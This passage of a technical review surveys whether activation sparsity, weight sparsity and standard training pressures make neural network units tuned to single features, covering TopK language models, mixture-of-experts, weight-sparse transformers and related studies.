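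To measure interpretability, they sampled 100 units from a model and had GPT-4o-mini, a language model, describe the text that activated each one most strongly. GPT-4o-mini then used only this description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the unit. Half of them did, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Units per MLP layer | Active units allowed | Score | 95% confidence interval |
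|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Same loss as the TopK model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Same width as the TopK model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| TopK | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Most of the improvement comes from TopK, not from the extra width. The test is more demanding than the one for softmax linear units because it includes moderately active and silent examples. It still gives little weight to weak responses. A score of 0.866 means the descriptions led to the wrong answer for about 13 percent of examples. The researchers also inspected 20 random units by hand at several levels of activity, and each responded to a recognizable concept, such as planning verbs, loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story.

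These models minimize cross-entropy, so they contradict the broadest version of Bricken and colleagues' conclusion, that activation sparsity can't yield interpretable units in a language model. They are compatible with the scarcity argument, because simple children's stories probably contain far fewer features than general text, and the TopK model has many units to represent them. If scarcity causes mixing, the scores should fall when the layers are made narrower and $K$ is kept at 8, which would be a direct test. Korznikov and colleagues trained and released models of this kind, but they compare scores for only one TopK model.

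They did study what happens when a dense layer has to imitate a sparse one. They took the middle layer of their main model and trained a layer of 1,024 units, with no limit on activity, to give the same output for the same input. The trained layer matched the original with a normalized error of 0.078. For each sparse unit, about 20 dense units accounted for 80 percent of the associated activity, and about 150 sparse units accounted for 80 percent of each dense unit's activity.

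One dense unit combined four unrelated sparse units: one that responded to the word "own" and predicted body parts, one that responded to "they" and predicted verbs, one that responded to "together" and predicted words such as "again", and one that responded to "upon" and predicted expressions of time. The dense units' weights also resembled the weighted averages of the corresponding sparse units' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Sparse units that were often active together tended to share the same dense units.

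This is what we would expect if polysemantic units were a compressed version of a larger set of feature-tuned ones. But the dense layer was eight times narrower and had no limit on activity, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The dense model of equal width scored 0.667, which suggests that its units are hard to interpret even without the compression.

### The price in width

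Korznikov and colleagues fitted the validation loss of their 35 models with the formula

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of MLP units divided by 256, the size of the residual stream. According to the formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 while keeping the loss constant requires about 2.3 times as many units. They take this as a sign that large language models could be very sparse without performing worse.

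The TopK model compares less favorably with dense models. It needed 8,192 units per layer to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024, and it has to compute the input to all 8,192 before selecting the eight largest.

Dead units limit the benefit of adding more units. Korznikov and colleagues reinitialized inactive units every 1,000 training steps, and only 3.5 percent of units were dead in their main model. When they doubled the width and kept $K$ at 8, 22.9 percent were dead, so the number of working units increased by only about 60 percent.

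The formula describes small models trained on simple stories, and the researchers acknowledge that features for abstract reasoning or world knowledge are beyond this scale. The formula also predicts loss, not interpretability. A model trained on general text might reach a good loss with far fewer units than features, and then Bricken and colleagues' argument would apply again.

Somewhat larger models trained on educational web pages have produced mixed results. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied TopK to the hidden state that each layer passes on, instead of to the MLP units. They kept 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 values in all but the last two layers, and phased in the limit over the first 20 percent of training. To measure selectivity, they calculated the entropy of each unit's average response across the vocabulary. In 24-layer models, the entropy was between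 6 and 7 with TopK, and mostly between 8 and 9.5 without it. Lower entropy means a unit responds to fewer tokens, but those tokens could still be unrelated, and setting most activities to zero would lower the entropy in any case.

In Takahashi and colleagues' largest model, the limit lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 64 to 33 percent, not far above the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 9.3 to 11.6. These results don't support their claim that the limit doesn't materially harm performance. The limit may be more harmful here than in Korznikov and colleagues' models because it applies to the channel that carries all information from one layer to the next.

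### Choosing from a large pool of units

Sparse activity need not harm performance if the network can choose from many units cheaply. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each MLP layer with a large pool of linear units and a separate gating network that selects eight of them for each token:

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} g_i\,w^{\text{out}}_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot z)$$

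Here $z$ is the layer's input and $g_i$ is the gating weight of unit $i$. (The full layer adds up several such sums.) The gating network saves computation by identifying each unit by a pair of scores, one from each of two short lists. It can choose among a million units by calculating only 2,000 scores, whereas ordinary TopK needs the activity of every unit.

Schug compared several types of layer in models with up to 4 billion parameters, using equal amounts of computation. The new layers were competitive at every budget and predicted text better than ordinary MLP layers. The selection step already makes the new layers nonlinear, and they worked best without an activation function. At the largest budget, their perplexity was 18.2 without one and 20.6 to 21.1 with SiLU, GELU or ReLU.

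The evidence for interpretability concerns groups of units. A small model trained on TinyStories tended to select similar groups for tokens with similar roles, such as characters' names or forms of "to be". When the model processed one noun with the group selected for another, its predictions shifted moderately towards adjectives that go with the other noun. These results don't show whether single units are feature-tuned, because a group can have a clear meaning even if each of its units belongs to many unrelated groups.

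Mixture-of-experts models, now common among large language models, activate units in blocks. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Designers choose this architecture mainly to save computation, but it also limits how many units can be active.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether units in mixture-of-experts models are more selective than units in dense models. In 12 language models, they tried to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, from the activity of 1 to 64 units. A single unit in a mixture-of-experts model often detected a concept almost as well as many units together, while single units in dense models did much worse. The result held when they compared a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1 billion parameters per token with a related dense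 model that uses 7 billion. Units were also more selective in models that activate about 6 percent of their experts than in one that activates 25 percent.

However, the method favors mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, the researchers chose the best expert in the best layer and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent to it. The router had already done some of the sorting, so the unit didn't have to recognize the concept in tokens sent elsewhere. A unit that detects a concept well may also respond to something outside the 58 concepts. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and Korznikov and colleagues describe the active units in such models as still polysemantic.

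In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found that superposition in toy models decreased as the number of experts grew and the total number of parameters stayed constant. They call these models more monosemantic, by which they mean that features overlap less, not that features align with units. The dense model represented more features per dimension and had a lower loss, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts increased. Some of the reduction in overlap therefore came from representing fewer features.

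### Rewarding single-feature units directly

If sparsity is only an indirect way to get feature-tuned units, one could reward them in the loss function. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues do this for image models with a score that measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another:

$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_{kn}\,a_{km}\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_{kn}\,a_{km}}$$

Here $a_{kn}$ is the activity of unit $k$ on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate, fixed image model. Their loss adds a penalty that falls as the average score rises. Comparing every pair of images would be too slow during training, but the similarities are dot products of vectors $h_n$, so the numerator equals

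$$\frac12\left(\Big\|\sum_n a_{kn}h_n\Big\|^2 - \sum_n a_{kn}^2\right)$$

which takes only one pass through the images.

The new loss made units in sparse autoencoders more selective in all 12 combinations of image model and autoencoder type. In the best case, the average share of a unit's activating images that belonged to its main class rose from 15 to 72 percent. In autoencoders with an L1 penalty, that share never exceeded 8 percent, even with the new loss.

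The researchers also used the loss while fine-tuning two image classifiers. Applying it directly to the existing network caused overfitting on a fixed set of images, so they added a layer and applied the loss there. One unit in that layer responded to only 73 images, compared with 2,837 for the unit of the same rank in a network without the loss. For one classifier, ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.3 to 80.9 percent at one of the four penalty strengths tested, but the other three gave slightly lower accuracy than no penalty. The experiment shows that a classifier can include a layer of more selective units with little change in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the loss makes the classifier's original units feature-tuned.

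The score also depends on how the model that supplies the similarities compares images. If that model rates two unrelated kinds of image as similar, a unit that responds to both will get a high score. The score will be low for a unit that responds to one abstract property shared by very different images.

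## Do sparse connections have the same effect?

A limit on active units, such as TopK, still allows every unit to read from the whole previous layer. Sparse connections instead restrict each unit to reading from and writing to a few places, however many units are active. Spreading a concept over many units or channels then uses up connections needed elsewhere in the network.

### Counting connections

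Suppose the two features from the rotation example arrive on separate input channels and have to leave on separate outputs. The aligned code needs one connection into each of its two units and one out of each, or four altogether. The code turned by 45 degrees needs eight, because each unit connects to both inputs and both outputs. The squared weights have the same sum in both codes, so weight decay favors neither, but a penalty on the number of connections would favor the aligned code.

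The number of connections also doesn't depend on how often the features occur, so the aligned code always has fewer. An L1 penalty on activity, by contrast, favored the turned code when the features were common. The difference in connections grows with the number of units that use a feature. If one unit writes a concept to a single channel and three later units read it, that takes four connections, compared with 16 if the concept is spread over four channels.

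Limiting the number of connections does less to prevent polysemantic units. The shared code $h = f_1 - f_2$ uses two connections into its one unit and two out, the same total as two separate units. The limit therefore discourages spreading one feature across several units, but not putting several features in one unit. It still allows extra units, because a wider layer can have the same number of connections. The two features can then move to separate units, which removes the interference between them.

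*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that sparse weights guarantee sparse interactions between features if we treat the units and channels as the features. This condition matters because units that mix features can also have few connections.

### Modules are not feature-tuned units

Biologists have a related idea, that brains are modular because building and maintaining connections takes resources. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested it in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* by simulating the evolution of small networks. One task was to recognize patterns on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. Selection for performance alone rarely produced modular networks. When selection also favored fewer connections, the networks split into modules and adapted faster to new tasks.

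A module is a group of units with many connections among themselves and few to the rest of the network, which is different from being feature-tuned. Suppose that each side of the retina has two features and two units, and that each unit reads both features on its side. The network has eight of the 16 possible connections and is perfectly modular, but every unit mixes two features. Feature-tuned units don't need modular wiring either, since four units that each read a single feature could all send their outputs to every unit in the next layer. Clune and colleagues' result is evidence that connection costs lead networks to separate largely unrelated tasks, but it doesn't show what individual units respond to.

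### Local receptive fields from sparse weights

In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) used a method called β-LASSO to make the weights of a fully connected network sparse. The network learned localized receptive fields, which such networks don't otherwise learn from photographs. β-LASSO adds an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights, and after each training step it sets every weight smaller in magnitude than $\beta\lambda$ to zero. With $\beta = 50$ and $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the threshold is 0.0005. A weight at zero can become nonzero again only if a single step moves it past the threshold.

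The network had about 256 million weights and learned to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Ordinary training produced dense filters, although neighboring weights tended to have similar values. β-LASSO produced sparse, local filters that sampled scattered pixels within a neighborhood. Accuracy rose from 78.6 to 85.2 percent, close to the 85.9 percent of a network whose architecture restricts each unit to a small window. The algorithm isn't told which pixels are neighbors, and shuffling the pixels the same way in every image would not change its accuracy, so the locality must come from the training images. Those images included artificially altered copies, which may have helped.

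Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, used no altered copies and removed weights by a simpler method, iterative magnitude pruning. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 32×32 pixels. They deleted the smallest 30 percent of the weights in each hidden layer, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. Thirteen rounds leave about 1 percent of the weights. Accuracy on the 1,000 categories was low throughout, but rose from under 9 percent to over 12 percent when 99 percent of the weights were gone.

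To measure locality, they counted how often two pixels connected to the same unit lie a given distance and direction apart. For unit $j$ and displacement $d$, the count is

$$S_j(d) = \sum_z m_j(z)\,m_j(z+d)$$

where $m_j(z)$ is 1 if the connection from pixel $z$ survives and 0 if it doesn't. A unit connected to three adjacent pixels in a row has two pairs that are one pixel apart and one pair that is two pixels apart. A unit connected to three scattered pixels has three pairs, mostly far apart. In the pruned network the connected pixels were close together. The best-connected units had patches or short lines of surviving weights, often with alternating signs across the line, as in a Gabor filter. Removing these units harmed accuracy much more than removing the least connected ones.

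Whether the surviving connections were local depended on both the data and the task. With only a small fraction of the images, they looked randomly placed. Pellegrini and Biroli also merged the 1,000 categories into ten classes. The connections were local when each class had a common theme, such as dogs, but not when the grouping was arbitrary. Random labels made little difference in Chowers and Weiss's experiments, but their convolutional networks had small windows built in.

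Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, showed that pruning, like the other routes to localization, depends on the non-Gaussian statistics of images. When they replaced the photographs with Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance, the surviving connections were diffuse. On real photographs, deleting weights at random didn't produce local fields either. Deleting the small weights all at once did, but the fields were noisier than those from repeated rounds of pruning.

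They propose that each round of pruning makes the units' summed inputs less Gaussian, which in turn makes the next round's connections more local. To test this, they calculated how removing each weight on its own would change the kurtosis of its unit's summed input. On average, pruning deleted weights in the round when their removal first made the distribution less Gaussian. This fits the proposed feedback loop, but it is a correlation, and they could not compare all possible choices of weights to delete.

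The summed inputs had positive excess kurtosis, whereas Lufkin and colleagues' theory requires negative excess kurtosis for localization. Redman and colleagues suggest that the training procedure may explain the difference. However, the theory's criterion applies to the pixel values, not the sums, so the two results may not conflict.

Whether sparse weights also make units feature-tuned is a separate question, which researchers have studied mainly in language models.

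### A language model with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. A zeroed weight could return if its next update made it large enough. The models started dense and gradually became sparser, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

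Gao and colleagues also limited activity, keeping only the largest quarter of values at each point where the model reads, processes or writes information. This limit is much milder than the one in Korznikov and colleagues' model. Adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and interpretability. Sparser weights also made activity in the residual stream sparser, as measured by kurtosis.

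The sparse and dense models were compared on 20 simple tasks written for the purpose, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. Each task's circuit was the smallest set of units and channels found that could still do the task while everything else was frozen at its average activity. At equal training loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense one. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

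The circuit for closing quotes has only nine connections. The first MLP layer writes to two channels at the token that opens the string. One channel is positive for either kind of quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head, which copies information between tokens, uses the first channel to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type. The model then predicts the matching closing quote.

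The two channels are the sum and the difference of "double quote" and "single quote", so they are an example of the code turned by 45 degrees. They are still easy to interpret because the attention head uses "a string opens here" and "which kind of quote", and it can read each from one channel. The units that write to these channels follow the unrotated code. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, one responds to double quotes and the other to single quotes. What counts as one feature therefore depends partly on what later parts of the network read.

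### Small circuits and single meanings

A small circuit shows that a task needs few connections, but it doesn't show that its units are used only for that task. The main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine. Gao and colleagues checked what the circuit's components respond to across the whole training data, and found that some but not all have exactly one meaning. Their example is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, but they say they picked it for its clarity.

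Results were less clean for more complicated tasks. To close a list with the right number of brackets, one model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and stores the nesting depth as the strength of a single channel. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would therefore dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in dense models of similar ability. But six channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without knowing the task in advance. Concepts in such circuits are also often spread over several units that have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that wider layers might fix this, or that a little superposition may always be advantageous.

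To prevent dead units, the training procedure keeps at least four nonzero weights for each unit, which could make the units look less feature-tuned than they otherwise would. Gao and colleagues suspect that this minimum keeps some irrelevant units alive and makes a random sample of units harder to interpret.

The method researchers use to find the circuits also has a problem. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on short stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. However, the search also found a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about ten components.

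Some components also changed their meaning when Drori removed the rest of the model. One was positive for male names in the full model, but negative for female names in the circuit. Inferring a unit's meaning from its role in a circuit can therefore be misleading. Drori criticizes the search method, not weight-sparse training itself, and a test that changes only one weight in the full model avoids much of the problem.

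### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim carried out such a test in July 2026. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers, set them to zero one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions as candidate rules for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

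To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where rule $f$ holds, the rule recovers

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

of the weight's effect. They calculated the same quantity for the places where the rule doesn't hold. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75 percent of the effect, its opposite recovered at most 25 percent, and it applied to no more than half of the text. These conditions exclude rules that succeed by being broad. A rule that picked out a random 40 percent of the text would recover only about 40 percent of the effect.

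The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column counts a weight only if its rule passed reliably on average across ten new samples of text. Drori's two models have the same architecture. Pythia-70m is a small dense model trained on general text.

| Model | Same text (%) | New text (%) | Reliable across ten samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
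| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's models give the most informative comparison because they share the same architecture and training text. Sparse training made a reliable rule about six times as likely. The advantage was much smaller on the text used to write the rules, where many of the dense model's rules passed by chance. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

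Even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may still have a simple role, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning or grammar. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss had reliable rules.

A unit with interpretable weights isn't necessarily tuned to one feature. If one of a unit's connections mattered only for cats and another only for cars, both weights would be interpretable, but the unit would be polysemantic. The real examples are less extreme. One unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, several of which matter for numbers of a particular length, such as two or three digits. A unit in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its 86 input weights increase its activity for those verbs, while others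 reduce it for related verbs such as "thought" and "believed". In both cases, the weights divide one recognizable feature into parts.

No study has yet scored units in weight-sparse and dense models with a test like the one Korznikov and colleagues used for TopK, so the evidence that sparse connections make units feature-tuned is less direct than the evidence that strict limits on activity do.

### The cost of sparse weights

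Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both for training and for use. Part of the reason is that chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, an H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work. Many units also stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

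Within the range Gao and colleagues tested, making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowered its loss and shrank its circuits. We would expect this from the count of connections, since extra units give features room to separate. But the team could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

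A sparse model might instead help explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with maps that translate each model's activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "while" had a weaker effect.

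## Which of these pressures are present in standard training?

Standard training doesn't include L1 penalties, TopK or forced weight sparsity, but many networks still end up with sparse activity. Whether this makes their units more feature-tuned depends on whether each part of standard training leaves fewer units active on each input and, separately, whether it favors the unit axes over rotated ones.

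### Sparse activity without a sparseness term

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Li, You and colleagues counted the active units in the MLP layers of transformers that use ReLU. Before training, about half the units are active on any input, because a random weighted sum is as likely to be positive as negative. In the trained T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 units in each MLP layer, an average of 2.7 percent were active, or about 83 units per layer. The layers ranged from 1.1 to 12.0 percent. In ViT-B/16, an image classifier, the average was 6.3 percent. ViT-B/16 normally uses GELU, but the researchers switched it to ReLU to count exact zeros. The switch lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

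Every unit in the first layer of a trained T5 model was active at least occasionally over 409,600 tokens, but about 93.5 percent were active on less than a tenth of the tokens. Wider layers had more active units, though these made up a smaller percentage of the layer.

Newer models show the same effect. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the share of active units in two language models that use squared ReLU. It fell from about 50 to 18 percent during training in a model with 162 million parameters, and was 7.3 percent in the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H-8B.

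Li and colleagues tested whether units are inactive because of the training data, for example because photographs and text consist of rare features that are absent from most inputs. They trained ViT on photographs with random labels and on images made of random pixels, and in both cases fewer than 10 percent of the units in every layer were active. When they used random images with random labels and never repeated a pair, some middle layers had 10 to 20 percent of their units active, still far below the half that were active before training.

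In that last experiment, the label of a new image can't be predicted, so the sparse activity can't reflect features that are useful for the task. Compared with photographs, random images made the first four layers sparser and the last few layers denser, so the data did have some influence.

### What the task loss contributes

The task loss depends only on the network's output. If we double a ReLU unit's input weights and halve its output weights, its activity doubles but the output stays the same. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't penalize activity. When units are scarce, it can even favor a unit that is on half the time, as in the example with one active unit and four features. Lufkin and colleagues showed that a task loss can produce localized receptive fields from non-Gaussian data, but that doesn't require sparse activity.

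At the very start of training, though, the gradient of the task loss does lower activity. Suppose the last layer adds up the output patterns $v_j$ of its units, each multiplied by the unit's activity $h_j$, and the loss is half the squared distance to the target $y$. For an active unit $i$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = v_i\cdot\Big(\sum_j v_jh_j - y\Big)$$

The initial output patterns are random, average to zero, and are independent of one another and of the target. When we average over them, every term vanishes except $\mathbb{E}\|v_i\|^2\,h_i$, which is positive, so gradient descent reduces the unit's activity. Li and colleagues proved this, along with a similar result for cross-entropy. An untrained unit adds only noise to the output, so reducing its activity reduces the error. ReLU passes no gradient to inactive units, so this pressure acts only on active units,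 and no opposite pressure switches the others back on.

The proof applies only to the start of training, since the output patterns soon depend on the targets. In T5, the share of active units kept falling for some time before leveling off, and the theorem doesn't explain why it then stayed low. Li and colleagues offer training dynamics only as a possible cause.

This pressure also doesn't determine which inputs should activate a unit. A preference for the unit axes has to come from elsewhere, and the best-supported source is the activation function, which acts on each unit separately. In Bird's experiments, activity clustered along whichever directions the activation function singled out, even when these weren't the unit axes.

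### Weight decay as an L1 penalty

Weight decay is a squared penalty, which normally sets nothing to zero. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, however, it has the same effect as an L1 penalty across units. Let unit $j$ have input weights $w_j$ and output weights $a_j$, so that the network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)$$

Weight decay adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j(\|w_j\|^2+\|a_j\|^2)$. For any positive number $c$, we can multiply $w_j$ by $c$ and divide $a_j$ by $c$ without changing the output. The unit's share of the penalty is then proportional to

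$$c^2\|w_j\|^2 + \frac{\|a_j\|^2}{c^2} \;\geq\; 2\,\|w_j\|\,\|a_j\|$$

with equality when the two terms are the same size. Since this rescaling costs nothing in task loss, a network that minimizes the total loss will have balanced weights, and its penalty will be

$$\lambda\sum_j \|w_j\|\,\|a_j\|$$

This is an L1 penalty on the units' strengths, where unit $j$ has strength $s_j = \|w_j\|\|a_j\|$. It can reduce a weak unit's strength to exactly zero, which removes the unit from the network.

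Weight decay penalizes a unit of a given strength equally whether it is active on every input or on one in a million, so it doesn't directly encourage sparse activity. Suppose one unit represents a feature that is present with probability $p$ and always has strength 1, and the network reproduces it with strength $s$. With weight decay, the loss is $\frac12p(1-s)^2+\lambda s$, and the best strength is $1-\lambda/p$, which falls as the feature becomes rarer. With an L1 penalty on activity, the loss is $\frac12p(1-s)^2+\lambda ps$, and the best strength is $1-\lambda$, however rare the feature.

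With $\lambda = 0.001$, weight decay leaves 99 percent of the strength of a feature present on 10 percent of inputs, but only half the strength of one present on 0.2 percent. Features present on 0.1 percent or less disappear. Weight decay therefore weakens rare features most, and these are the features that suit a sparse code best. This fits the earlier result that strong weight decay reduced the number of features in superposition.

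Weight decay can nevertheless favor the unit axes. In the example with two rare features, the turned code needs a third ReLU unit, which raises the penalty from $2\lambda$ to $3\lambda$ because each unit has a strength of 1. But this preference may be too weak to matter, because a penalty on weights alone did not separate the factors in Whittington and colleagues' simulations.

The derivation applies only partly to current language models. In a SwiGLU layer, we can still rescale $w_{\text{in}}$ against the output weights, which gives an L1 penalty on the product of their lengths, but the gate weights have an ordinary squared penalty. Developers also usually combine the Adam optimizer with a form of weight decay that skips Adam's gradient adjustment, so training doesn't minimize exactly this penalty.

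### Gradient noise and large steps

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes a noisy estimate of the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) argue in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that this noise makes features sparse if the steps are large enough. They show that a step of SGD is equivalent to a step along the exact gradient with random errors in the training labels, and that these errors shrink as the loss falls. The noise soon fades if the steps are small, but large steps make the weights bounce from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, so the loss stops falling and the noise persists.

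Noise can shrink a quantity if the noise is proportional to that quantity. If we multiply a number at each step by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, its average stays the same. But one increase and one decrease together leave 99 percent of it, so after 1,000 steps it is typically less than 1 percent of its starting value. In a ReLU network, an example contributes noise to a unit's input weights only if it activates the unit. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore conjecture that the noise drives each unit towards being active on as few training examples as possible, while the gradient preserves the activity needed to fit the data. Earlier theory supports this for a very simple linear model, but not for networks in general.

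They tested the idea on DenseNet, a convolutional network, using three datasets of small photographs and no weight decay. In the network's last block, the share of distinct active units was typically 50 to 60 percent with small steps and 10 to 20 percent with large ones. On CIFAR-100, large steps also reduced the test error from 60 to 35 percent. Noise and large steps both seem to be necessary for the sparsest solutions. In the simple linear model, SGD with small steps gave less sparse solutions, and large steps along the exact gradient, which has no noise, didn't reach the sparsest one.

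These percentages reflect redundancy between units as well as activation sparsity. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted units whose activities had a correlation of at least 0.95 as one unit, so a layer with half its units active could still score 10 percent if many were near copies. The comparison also favors large steps, because with small steps the early and middle layers stayed close to their random initial weights and so had hardly learned any features.

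Errors in the labels have a similar effect. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports sparse activity in experiments ranging from a single unit with random label errors to ResNet20, an image classifier trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing is a common technique that replaces targets of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values.

Neither study tested whether the units were tuned to features. The closest evidence comes from *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, where higher learning rates gave more monosemantic units at the same loss. This was also true when some features were much more frequent than others, as with words in a text. There, new monosemantic units kept appearing long after the loss had leveled off, because the network learned rare features late and they hardly affected the loss. But a higher learning rate changes more than the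 noise, so these experiments don't identify the cause.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. Andriushchenko and colleagues' theory assumes that the network can fit its training data perfectly, and a model that sees most of its text only once cannot do that.

### Dropout and noisy inputs

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Suppose each unit stays on with probability $q$, and the network multiplies the activity of the remaining units by $1/q$ to compensate. For a layer that feeds a linear output $f$, the average squared error is

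$$\|f-y\|^2 + \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j \|a_j\|^2h_j^2$$

The second term penalizes the sum of the units' squared contributions. If one unit contributes 1 to the output, the sum is 1, but if two identical units contribute ½ each, the sum is only ½. Dropout therefore favors backup copies, and so more active units. The copies could all be tuned to the same feature, but this term doesn't require it. The aligned code and the code turned by 45 degrees have the same squared penalty, so dropout doesn't favor either.

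*Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) lists dropout among the methods for making activity sparse. The calculation gives no reason to expect dropout to do this in a single layer with squared error, although deeper networks may behave differently. Developers of large language models often train without dropout anyway.

Noise in the input has a clearer effect. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct clean inputs from noisy ones, and the more noise they added, the fewer units were active.

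The ReLU threshold explains why. Suppose the noise shifts a unit's summed input by a random amount with standard deviation 1. If the input without noise is 3, nearly all the noise passes through, and the mean squared error in the unit's activity is about 1. If the input is exactly at the threshold, the error is 0.5. If it is −3, the error is only 0.0002. A unit that is firmly off therefore blocks nearly all the noise, and the network does best if units are active only when they contribute enough to justify the noise they let in. Different input weights also help, because units with similar weights pass on the same noise, and their errors add up.

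The trained units had negative biases, as this argument predicts. When the inputs were small photographs, many units also learned localized fields like those of V1 or retinal cells. A standard approximation treats input noise as a penalty on how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. Bricken and colleagues found that this penalty alone produces neither sparse activity nor localized fields, probably because the approximation leaves out what happens at the threshold.

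They also added noise in front of each MLP layer of a small language model. At one noise level, the share of active units in its three layers was 6, 2 and 13 percent, compared with 17, 18 and 30 percent without noise. The difference remained after they removed the noise, with no significant loss of performance. With noise, however, AlexNet's accuracy on new images fell from 82 to about 62 percent, and its activity was sparse mainly because many units had died.

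Whether a network becomes sparse by itself evidently depends on its architecture and task. When Bricken and colleagues trained networks without noise, a language model had well below the initial 50 percent of its units active, but a classifier with one hidden layer had 66 percent active. Their conclusion that networks don't usually become sparse by themselves seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but both sets of results can be right.

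Language models don't normally receive noisy inputs during training, but diffusion models do, because they generate images by removing noise. Bricken and colleagues suggest that input noise might make units less polysemantic, but they didn't measure this. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* found that noise inside the units can make them more polysemantic.

### Adam and the axes of the residual stream

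Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. This makes the step depend on the choice of axes. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves them in that proportion, while Adam moves both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, take the step, and turn them back, plain gradient descent takes the same step as before, but Adam moves in the direction (1, 0).

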